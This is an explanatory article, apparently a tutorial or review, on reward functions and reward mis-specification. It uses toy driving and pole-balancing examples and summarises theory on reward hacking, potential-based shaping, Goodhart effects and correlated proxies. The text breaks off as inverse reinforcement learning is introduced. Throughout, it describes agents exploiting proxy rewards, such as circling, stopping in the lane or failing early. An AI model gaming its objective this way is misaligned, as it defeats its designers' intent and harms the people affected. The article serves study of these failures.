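# Inferring reward from human behaviour, and how rewards are mis-specified in driving and control tasks

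## What a reward function is, shown with a car horn and a balanced pole

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and Atari games and control robots, and much work applies it to driving. Someone has to supply the reward function each time, and the program's behaviour depends heavily on what that person writes.

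Writing a reward function is easy for chess, because the rules already define a win, but harder for driving. A good drive is safe, reasonably quick and legal, and it doesn't make the passengers sick or wake the street. People who agree on that list will still disagree about how much each item should count, so designers write down something simpler than what they want. A program can then get a high score while behaving badly, which researchers call reward mis-specification. One response is to stop writing reward functions by hand and infer what people value from what they do. This can also fail, mostly because people's actions reflect their mistakes and habits as well as their goals.

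Two toy problems can introduce nearly all the terms. In one, a car must decide whether to sound its horn. In the other, a cart must keep a pole balanced upright.

### The basic terms

The pole is the easier place to start. A hinge joins an upright pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and a program keeps the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. The problem comes ready-made as CartPole in Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the task's documentation page, gives the rules, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the field, gives the standard definitions:

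- The agent is the program that learns and acts. Everything else, including the cart, the pole and the track, is the environment.
- A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. In CartPole it consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An agent that sees only part of the state has an observation instead. This is the usual condition of a car, since a parked van can hide a child.
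- An action is what the agent does at one step. CartPole allows a push to the left or a push to the right, both of fixed force.
- A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. "Push towards the side the pole is leaning" is a policy. A policy may involve chance, in which case π gives each action a probability.
- A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). Many authors call it an episode.
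- The reward function R gives a number to each step, rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The number may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows.
- The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T.

Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return. It uses the expected return because one policy can produce many trajectories. For instance, CartPole starts every attempt with slightly different random values for the four numbers.

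Many methods also discount later rewards, meaning they give them less weight. They multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . One reason is that an endless sum of rewards may have no finite value, while a discounted sum usually does. Another is the intuition that a benefit now is better than the same benefit later. CartPole gives a reward of +1 per step, so without discounting, an attempt that lasts 500 steps has twice the return of one that lasts 250. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 99.3 and 91.9, so the agent gains little from the second 250 steps.

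### The price of a honk

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian who is looking at a phone and about to step off the kerb. The chance of a crash is 5% if the car stays silent and 1% if it honks. A crash carries a penalty of 100. (These figures are made up, and the unit does not matter.) The expected crash penalty is then 0.05 × 100 = 5 if the car stays silent and 0.01 × 100 = 1 if it honks, so honking reduces it by 4. Honking also disturbs people. If the true penalty for that disturbance is 1, the total expected penalty is 2 for honking and 5 for staying silent, so the car should honk.

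The example uses costs because they are more natural here. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. Control engineers tend to minimise costs, while reinforcement learning researchers tend to maximise rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) presents both terms together.

In this toy world, the figures 100 and 1 make up the true reward, which is the reward function that would rank outcomes as the designers, or others affected by the driving, would rank them. Outside toy worlds, people usually can't write down the true reward in full. Driving has many attributes and many stakeholders, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* stresses, and what counts as good driving changes with the context. The agent therefore trains on a proxy reward, a function somebody supplies in place of the true one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) say in *The Effects of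 Reward Misspecification* that designers choose a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise than the true reward.

Now let the designer get everything right except the penalty for honking, and assume that training works perfectly.

| Penalty in the proxy | Proxy cost of silence | Proxy cost of honking | What the trained car does | True cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Honks | 2 |
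| 1 | 5 | 2 | Honks | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Stays silent | 5 |

With a penalty of 5, the car never honks at the pedestrian with the phone. In a thousand such encounters it has about 50 crashes, while a car that honked would have about 10. Yet no other policy would score better on the proxy reward. Behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward is called reward hacking, even when it is neither clever nor surprising, as in this case.

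A penalty of 0 looks harmless in the table only because the table covers one kind of encounter. With a cyclist on the far side of the road, a honk might cut the chance of a crash from 0.02% to 0.01%. That reduces the expected harm from crashes by 0.01 but causes 1 of nuisance. A car with no penalty for honking would honk anyway, and if it passed two hundred such cyclists in a day, it would cause 200 of nuisance to prevent 2 of expected crash harm. A car should neither stay silent in every encounter nor honk in all of them. The test of driving programs in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly scores progress in scenes that call for the horn and penalises inappropriate honking in others.

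A proxy reward can use different numbers from the true reward and still produce the same behaviour. The car honks whenever 100 times the drop in crash probability exceeds the penalty. If the penalty were 3 instead of the correct 1, the car would still honk at the pedestrian with the phone, because that honk is worth 4. It would wrongly stay silent only in encounters where a honk is worth between 1 and 3. Doubling every number, including the one for crashes, would not change the car's behaviour at all. A mis-specified reward is therefore usefully defined as a proxy reward that ranks some policies differently from the true reward. This also suggests that a faulty reward function can pass testing if the tests leave out the encounters where it changes the car's behaviour.

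A single correct penalty for honking may not exist. Suppose the nuisance is 1 by day and 6 at night beside a block of flats, with the crash figures unchanged. By day the car should honk, since the total harm is 2 if it honks and 5 if it stays silent. At night it should stay silent, since honking raises the total to 1 + 6 = 7 and silence keeps it at 5. Any single penalty below 4 makes the car honk at both times, and any penalty above 4 silences it at both. If the encounters divide equally between day and night, the average harm is 4.5 for always honking, 5 for never honking, and 3.5 for a car that can tell day from night and honks only by day.

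The obvious fix is to make the penalty depend on the time and place, much as the law already does. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a section of Britain's Highway Code, allows drivers to use the horn only while their vehicle is moving and only to warn others of their presence. It also bans the horn in built-up areas between 11.30 pm and 7 am, when honking can disturb residents, as robotaxis did in 2024 by honking at one another in a San Francisco car park at night. Both the night ban and the ban on honking while stationary have an exception for when another road user poses a danger. A 5% chance of a crash would presumably qualify, so the Code would support honking at night, even though staying silent scores higher with the toy numbers.

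Anyone who agrees with the Code should conclude that the toy numbers are wrong. Either 6 is too high for a disturbed household or 100 is too low for a crash; any crash penalty above 150 would reverse the night-time answer. With hand-written rewards, the figures often look reasonable one at a time, and only a worked case shows what they imply together.

### Counting other people's honks

A designer who can't decide how much to penalise the car for honking might try to measure annoyance directly. Other drivers honk when something annoys them, so the designer could count honks with a microphone and penalise the car for each one it receives.

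This is a different proxy, and adjusting the penalty won't fix its faults. It doesn't penalize the noise the car makes. It counts annoyance only from people who have horns, which excludes pedestrians, most cyclists and people asleep in nearby flats. It also counts honks that are warnings, even though the car being warned may have done nothing wrong.

The larger problem is that drivers sometimes honk at good driving. Suppose stopping for a pedestrian who might cross removes a 1% chance of a crash, which avoids an expected crash penalty of 1, and the driver behind honks at such stops 30% of the time. If the car is penalized 5 for each honk it receives, stopping adds an expected honk penalty of 1.5. This is more than the crash penalty it avoids, so the trained car drives on.

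The surest way to avoid honks is to drive where nobody is near enough to honk. A car under this proxy can score better by taking empty back roads, waiting for a much longer gap in traffic than it needs, or travelling at three in the morning, none of which makes it more considerate. A penalty for lateness would limit this, but the designer would again have to choose a number, this time for how much lateness counts against honks.

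### When the learner is at fault

Bad behaviour after training does not prove that the reward function is bad, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* distinguishes a faulty measure of performance from a faulty optimiser of it. Under a penalty of 5, silence is the car's best available policy, so more training won't make it honk. Under a penalty of 1, silence loses 5 points on the proxy and honking loses 2. A car that stays silent under that penalty has not learned its task, perhaps because it hardly ever tried the horn during training. The two cars behave identically, but the first needs a different reward function and the second needs better training.

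When someone can demonstrate the behaviour they want, a simple check compares its proxy return with that of the behaviour the agent learned. The learner is at fault if the wanted behaviour scores higher, and the reward function is at fault if it scores lower. Both can be at fault at once, and a bad reward function may then go unnoticed for a while because the learner is too weak to exploit it.

Strictly speaking, the discount factor γ is not part of the reward function, but it is part of what the agent maximises. Suppose a crash would come three seconds after the decision to honk, and the agent takes ten decisions a second. With γ = 0.99, a crash thirty steps ahead counts as about 74 instead of 100, so the honk is worth about 3 and a car with the correct honking penalty of 1 still honks. With γ = 0.9, the crash counts as about 4.2 and the honk is worth 0.17, so the car doesn't honk, even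 though the designer set both the crash penalty and the honking penalty correctly. OpenAI adds that practitioners frequently blur the line between discounted and undiscounted return by setting up an algorithm to maximise the undiscounted return while using a discount factor in its estimates.

### The pole, and the sign of a number

CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step, including the last. An attempt fails and ends when the pole leans more than 12° from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. Otherwise it ends after 500 steps, so the highest possible return is 500. Gymnasium sets the threshold for good performance at 475.

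The rule is simple and leaves a lot out. A pole that stands perfectly still for 500 steps earns 500, but so does one that swings between 11° on one side and 11° on the other, and so does a cart that creeps steadily outward and would run past the limit on step 501. Whether these differences matter depends on the true reward. Swaying doesn't matter to someone who only wants the pole not to fall, but it does to someone who wants to stand a camera on top of it. In the second case, the proxy gives equal reward to two policies that the true reward would separate, and chance during training determines which one the agent learns. This is a milder error than the horn penalty of 5, which favours the worse policy.

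If the reward is −1 per step instead of +1, the return becomes minus the number of steps, so perfect balancing scores −500. A cart that pushes in only one direction drops the pole within about ten steps and scores about −10. The best policy is therefore to drop the pole as soon as possible, and a competent learner will learn it.

A reward of −1 per step is standard for an agent that has to escape from a maze, because the episode ends in success and the agent should hurry. In CartPole the episode ends early only in failure, so the same reward favours failing quickly. A car has the same problem if it receives −1 per second, to discourage dawdling, and −100 for a crash that ends the trip. With ten minutes still to drive, crashing immediately gives a total reward of −100, which is higher than the −600 for finishing safely.

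Gymnasium also offers an older version of the CartPole reward, which gives 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step where the agent fails. Without discounting, a fall on step 10 and a fall on step 400 both score −1, and only an attempt that reaches the cap scores better. With γ = 0.99, the earlier fall scores about −0.90 and the later one about −0.02. Both versions of the reward are meant to keep the pole up, but they give a half-trained agent very different information about whether it is improving.

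Designers often add extra reward to guide learning, on top of the reward for the outcome they want. This is called reward shaping. A car rewarded only on arrival may never arrive during its early attempts, and so never learn anything. A small bonus for each metre of progress helps it learn, but the bonus is now part of what the car maximises. If the bonus counts metres driven rather than metres nearer the destination, the car can earn reward by driving round the block.

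Sometimes the code differs from the reward the designer had in mind. The changelog of Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, a relative of CartPole, lists a bug, since fixed, that gave the reward for a "healthy" pendulum on every step, even when the pendulum had fallen. The bug probably did little harm, assuming that a fall ended the attempt and so the bug added only one extra reward. CartPole also gives a reward on the final step, by design.

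### The control engineer's version

Control engineers had a different way of writing the task, and it deals with the swaying pole directly. They charge for every departure from the ideal position, in proportion to its square. The general form is

c(x, u) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu,

where x lists the state numbers, measured from the pole's upright rest position, u is the push, and Q and R are tables of weights (this R has nothing to do with the reward function). In the simplest case the formula says: square each number, multiply it by its weight, and add up the results.

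The method built on this cost is the linear quadratic regulator. It is popular because, if the system is linear, an engineer can solve for the best policy instead of searching for it by trial and error. Linear means that the rates of change are weighted sums of the state numbers and the push. The best policy is also linear, so the push is a fixed weighted sum of the state numbers. The lecture notes *LQR* rank such solutions among the most effective and widely used methods in robotics. A real cart and pole are not linear, so Tedrake (2009), in notes for a course at MIT, first approximates their equations with linear ones near the upright position and then applies the method. DFKI Underactuated Lab's *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)* does the same for a double pendulum, in which one pole hangs from the end of another.

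Gymnasium has a reward of this shape too, in a task called Pendulum:

r = −(θ² + 0.1 × (angular velocity)² + 0.001 × torque²),

where θ is the angle from upright in radians. The best possible reward is 0, for a pendulum that is upright and motionless with no torque on it, and the worst is about −16.3. Under the angle term alone, a pole that swings 11° to either side costs roughly 9 over 500 steps, and a still pole costs nothing. CartPole's +1 could not tell them apart.

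This finer judgement requires somebody to choose the weights. The largest torque in Pendulum is 2, so a step at full torque lowers the reward by 0.004, as much as a step spent leaning 3.6°. Whether those two penalties should be equal depends on the motor, the battery and the purpose of the exercise, and can't be worked out from the formula. Squaring the angle is also partly a convenience. It makes a lean of 10° four times as bad as a lean of 5°, whereas for someone carrying a tray of glasses, anything up to 5° may be fine and anything beyond it a disaster.

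A quadratic cost can cause the same problem as the −1 reward. The reward at each step is negative or at best zero, so if a fall ended the attempt, falling early could give a higher total than continuing. Pendulum avoids this by having no failure condition. Every attempt runs for 200 steps, and a pendulum left hanging down keeps accumulating penalties.

### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

The faults in these examples fall into a few types. Pan and colleagues name them and give some illustrations from road traffic.

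Misweighting means that the proxy includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Suppose the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which matters because of carbon emissions. A proxy that gives acceleration too little weight will under-penalise emissions. The horn penalties of 0 and 5 are also examples of misweighting, as is a torque weight of 0.001 for a robot with a small battery.

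A proxy may instead use the wrong measure of the right concept, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological misspecification. For example, congestion can be measured by average commute time or by average speed. Long commutes and low speeds normally occur together, but if most cars move fast and a few never arrive, the average speed is high even though the average commute is long. Similarly, honks received are a wrong measure of annoyance, and steps without a fall are a wrong measure of steadiness.

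The remaining fault is scope, where the proxy measures the right thing over too short a time or too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. A designer who sets the horn penalty by asking people at noon, then runs the car at midnight, makes the same kind of error. CartPole's 500-step cap is another example if the pole has to stay up for an hour, because the creeping cart earns the maximum reward.

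The boundaries between these types are blurry. Leaving a consideration out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which sounds like misweighting, yet Pan and colleagues class a pandemic-policy proxy that ignores political cost as ontological. Of the nine faulty proxies they built for their experiments, four are cases of misweighting, four are ontological and one is a case of scope. These counts reflect which proxies they chose to build, not how common each fault is in practice. The distinction still matters for repairs, because adjusting a weight can fix misweighting but can't make honks received a good measure of consideration for others.

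### Writing a reward or inferring one

People wrote down all the reward functions above. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from people's behaviour, by working out which reward function would explain it. Suppose a driver who weighs crashes at 100 honks when the honk is worth 4 and stays silent when it is worth 2. Without asking the driver for a number, we can infer that their penalty for the nuisance must be between 2 and 4. More observations, by night as well as by day, could narrow the range and show how it shifts with the hour.

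However, this inference assumes that the driver saw the pedestrian, judged the risk correctly and acted on the comparison. If the driver was adjusting the radio at the time, the silence is not evidence about nuisance. Every method of this kind needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs lead to actions. A wrong human model produces a wrong reward even when the records of behaviour are perfect. Many different reward functions can also explain the same actions, so behaviour usually doesn't identify a single one.

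Inverse reward design (IRD) combines the two approaches. It treats a reward function that someone wrote as evidence about the true reward, given the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer set a honking penalty of 1 while thinking of busy streets at midday, that number is good evidence about the right penalty there, but much weaker evidence about the right penalty outside a row of flats at two in the morning. A car that took this into account would treat the night-time penalty as unknown.

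## Theory: what happens when a proxy reward is optimised

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives an early example of a proxy reward going wrong. It describes a program trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At each step of the balancing task, the program received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to lean into a turn. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. Randløv reported in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998), that the program fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

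To get the bicycle to the goal, the researchers added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their paper, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Suppose the radius is 30 metres and the goal is far away. Each lap takes the bicycle 60 metres towards the goal and then 60 metres back. The program is rewarded for the first half of the lap and not penalised for the second, so it earns reward on every lap without making any overall progress.

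### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring positions has a reward of −1, the final move to the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. A designer who wants faster learning might add 3 to the reward for every forward move. In the last column of the table, the designer also subtracts 3 from the reward for every backward move.

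| | Original reward | Bonus for forward moves only | Bonus forward, charge backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One lap (forward and back) | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| First position straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the one-sided bonus, a lap earns 1 point, so the agent can always do better by riding another lap before it finishes. Adding the penalty for going back makes a lap lose 2 points, as it did originally.

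Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. The theorem says that extra reward of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the extra reward over an attempt with N steps, discounting as usual:

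[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The middle terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the first and last. The agent can't influence the first, Φ(s₀), because it starts there. The last term goes to zero if the attempt never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

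Attempts at driving and balancing do end, however, and they end in several ways. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can then change the best policy. In his example one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped reward favours the worse state whenever γ is above 10/99. His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a time limit. (Klassen's goal can keep its 9 because every attempt that ends does so there.)

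Setting the final potential to zero keeps the shaping from favouring a crash over safe waiting, even though it gives a car a bonus for crashing. Suppose the potential is minus the number of kilometres left, there is no discounting, and the car starts 10 km from its destination. A crash with 1 km left then earns a bonus of 1, but the shaping adds 10 in total to every attempt, whatever the car does. Without the adjustment, the crashed car keeps 9 points of shaping, while a car that waits safely at the start until time runs out gets none. Crashing then scores better than waiting if the crash penalty is below 9.

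Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, a designer can't be sure that extra reward of any other form will leave the best policy unchanged. This matters for driving because published driving rewards often include shaping. The theorem applies to both driving and balancing if the ends of episodes are handled carefully, but it guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward. A car with a horn penalty of 5 will stay silent with or without potential-based shaping. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, but anyone who knew that would have largely solved the task already, so designers use estimates such as distance instead.

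### How rare a safe proxy is

Potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing the ranking of policies. A designer might accept something looser, such as a proxy that treats some policies as equal when they aren't but never prefers the worse of two. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

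J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable pair is uninteresting if both functions rank all the policies identically or if one function gives every policy the same return.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans or skips each room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

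If the robot can act at random, the two-room proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, earns an average of 0.1 under this proxy, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns nothing, even though its true value is ten times that of the attic policy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that there is room to nudge every action probability in either direction, then the only unhackable pairs of reward functions are uninteresting ones. This follows because expected return is linear. It is the sum, over every combination of state and action, of the reward for that combination times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to use it. If these visit counts are coordinates on a map, the return for each reward function has straight, parallel contour lines. When the lines for two functions run in different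 directions, around any point there is a wedge in which one return rises and the other falls. An open set always includes part of such a wedge, but a finite set may miss it.

Skalse and colleagues stated that interesting unhackable proxies always exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with that ranking or reverse it.

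How the impossibility result applies to driving depends largely on which set of policies is considered. Programs in training usually give each action a probability, so the result applies to them. It still applies if only good policies are considered, because the set of all policies within some fixed margin of the best also contains an open set. But a company choosing among five finished versions of its driving software is choosing from a finite set, and a simple proxy may rank those five without reversing the true reward's order for any pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, the best one under the proxy and a reference policy.

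The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a car meets two kinds of pedestrian, and honking reduces the expected crash penalty by 4 for the first kind and by 2 for the second. The true penalty for honking is 1, but the proxy's is 1.5, so the net gains from honking are 3 and 1 under the true reward and 2.5 and 0.5 under the proxy. Honking at everyone is optimal under both. But consider two worse policies, one that honks at the first kind 30% of the time and never at the second, and one that honks only at the second kind. Their values are 0.75 and 0.5 under the proxy, and 0.9 and 1 under the true reward, so the order is reversed. The pair of reward functions is therefore hackable, even though a car trained successfully on this proxy would behave perfectly. Hackability means that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true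 reward, but it doesn't indicate whether training will make such a change or how much harm would follow.

### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that the proxy omits some of the things people value. Their model describes the world by L attributes. The true reward is people's utility, which rises with every attribute. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room for further increases. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer writes a proxy that rises with only some of the attributes, and a robot raises the proxy's value in small steps as far as the constraint allows.

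Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would increase, so the process would not have converged.

This proof depends on scarcity. If the omitted attribute didn't compete with the others for anything, lowering it would gain the robot nothing.

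The second theorem concerns how low utility can fall. It requires that, for any level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, since each further gain in one attribute is worth less compared with what it takes from the others. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

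A driving reward might omit passenger comfort. For example, suppose a car has to travel 36 metres from one stop line to the next. It accelerates at a constant a m/s² for half the distance and brakes at the same rate for the other half, which takes 2√(36/a) seconds in total. The true cost is the travel time in seconds plus 0.5a² for discomfort, but the proxy counts only the travel time.

| Acceleration a (m/s²) | Seconds (proxy cost) | Discomfort | True cost |
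|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 8 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 32 | 36.2 |

If training starts from gentle driving, it helps the passengers at first, because they also want to arrive. Above an acceleration of about 2 m/s², each further second saved adds more discomfort than it is worth, but the proxy reward keeps rising until the tyres lose their grip, at roughly 8 m/s² on a dry road.

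The first theorem therefore applies quite well to this case. Time and comfort compete, and a thoroughly trained car would reduce comfort to its minimum. The second theorem's conclusion of unlimited harm does not apply, because tyre grip limits how uncomfortable the ride can get. A proxy that omitted the risk of killing someone would come much closer to that theorem's worst case.

In CartPole, a balancing task, the reward omits steadiness, but letting the pole sway frees nothing that could raise the return above 500. Pendulum would fit the theorem better if its reward left out the small torque penalty, because torque helps get the pendulum upright sooner.

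Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. A cap of 2 m/s² on acceleration is a crude version of this, and a car that then minimised time alone would have a true cost of 10.5. However, an engineer would have to remember comfort to think of adding the cap. The second remedy is to let people revise the proxy as conditions change, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment. In the model, this works if the robot doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

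### Why the true reward rises before it falls

In the comfort example, training first improves the true reward and then makes it worse. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

This analysis also represents each policy by its visit counts, called its occupancy measure. The points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which never choose at random. Because return is linear in these counts, a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face.

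Suppose a car at a junction with a poor view can wait, creep forward or go. The true rewards are 0 for waiting, 3 for creeping and 1 for going. The proxy swaps the rewards for creeping and going. Let x be the probability that the car creeps and y the probability that it goes. Since x and y can't add up to more than 1, the possible policies fill a triangle.

Training starts with a car that always waits, at x = 0 and y = 0. The proxy rises fastest if y grows three times as fast as x. The true return, 3x + y, also rises along this path, and reaches 1.5 where the path meets the edge of the triangle, at x = 0.25 and y = 0.75. From there, the car can improve its proxy return only by replacing creeping with going, so it moves along the edge to y = 1. Its proxy return rises from 2.5 to 3, while its true return falls from 1.5 to 1.

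If the true and proxy rewards point in directions less than 90° apart and training starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of the path increases both rewards. The path turns each time it hits a new face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small. For example, the proxy reward with a horn penalty of 1.5 is about 7° from the true reward, which has a penalty of 1, and optimising either one leads to the same corner.

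Karwowski and colleagues use this to derive a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy return by |R| cos φ per unit of distance, where |R| is the length of the proxy's arrow. In the worst case, the true reward lies at an angle of φ + θ to the step. The step can therefore lower the true return if φ + θ exceeds 90°, that is, if cos φ < sin θ. So the designer should stop as soon as the next step would raise the proxy return by less than |R| sin θ per unit of distance.

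At the junction, θ is about 53° and |R| is about 3.16, so the threshold is about 2.5. The first stretch gains 3.16 per unit, but movement along the edge gains only 1.41, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the edge, with a true return of 1.5. Stopping there avoids the later loss, but this return is half of what a car that always crept would earn.

The tests used small artificial problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly drawn reward functions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of problem. It loses reward because it stops as soon as the return under any reward function within θ could fall, even if the true return would have kept rising. The 19.3% can't be taken as a rate for driving, where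 reward functions aren't drawn at random.

The hard part of applying the rule to a car is finding the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgements could provide an estimate, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low. For a pole-balancing task, a designer could often write down the true reward and calculate θ exactly, but could then train on the true reward instead of the proxy.

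### Proxies that track the true reward under ordinary behaviour

Designers usually pick a proxy that goes along with what they want in the situations they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this habit. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

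Imagine a designer who rewards a car on a motorway for its gap to the vehicle ahead, measured in seconds and capped at 10.

| Situation | Share of ordinary driving | Proxy reward (gap) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-second gap | 1/3 | 1 | −6 |
| 2-second gap | 1/3 | 2 | −2 |
| 3-second gap | 1/3 | 3 | −1 |
| Stopped in the lane | 0 | 10 | −50 |

In ordinary driving, the proxy reward has a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward. However, a car maximises the proxy by stopping in the lane and letting the traffic ahead disappear. The average proxy reward then rises from 2 to 10, while the average true reward falls from −3 to −50. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a similar breakdown in correlation in a traffic simulator, where average speed is correlated with commute times until the trained cars block a motorway on-ramp.

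They also prove a lower limit on how well a policy π must do:

[J(π, R) − J(base, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(base, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) }.

Here R is the true reward and R̃ the proxy, J is the average reward per step (with later steps discounted), and the σs are standard deviations under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the policy's mix of situations departs from the base policy's, and is 0 if the two are the same. For a car that always keeps a 3-second gap, χ² is 2, and the formula guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 1.74. The actual improvement is 2, from −3 to −1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives a tighter lower bound, which is exactly 2 for this car. Both results have led to training methods that penalise departures from the base policy.

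Neither guarantee covers the car that stops in its lane, because both apply only if the new policy sticks to things the base policy sometimes does. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation does not restrict rewards for behaviour the base policy never shows.

This limitation is serious for driving because recorded human driving is a natural base policy, but the worst events are rare in it. If ordinary drivers in the example spent one step in a thousand stopped in the lane, the correlation would be 0.58 instead of 0.94. A designer whose recordings missed those steps would calculate 0.94 and be falsely reassured. The calculation also requires somebody to assign a true value to each recorded situation.

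The definition excludes some cases that seem like reward hacking. If the only pedestrian a car ever meets is the one with the phone, a horn penalty of 5 makes silence score higher under the proxy exactly where honking scores higher under the true reward. The correlation is then −1, so Laidlaw and colleagues would class the penalty as a bad proxy and wouldn't call the silent car a reward hacker. CartPole's reward is +1 on every step of an attempt, so its correlation with the true reward is undefined unless the designer also counts the time after a fall as steps worth 0. Pendulum's reward varies from step to step, so a designer could check it against the true reward while an ordinary hand-tuned controller held the pendulum up. But such a controller hardly ever produces violent swings, so the check would reveal little about how the reward treats them.

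## Theory: what behaviour can reveal about reward

If hand-written rewards go wrong easily, a designer might prefer to infer the reward from examples of good driving. Arora and Doshi (2021) illustrate this with a freeway entry ramp, where recordings of past merges could show how a typical driver weighs safety against speed.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that we know the environment's states, its actions, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. It also needs either a person's policy or recorded trajectories. In the simplest version, a reward function explains a policy if no other policy has a higher expected return under that reward function.

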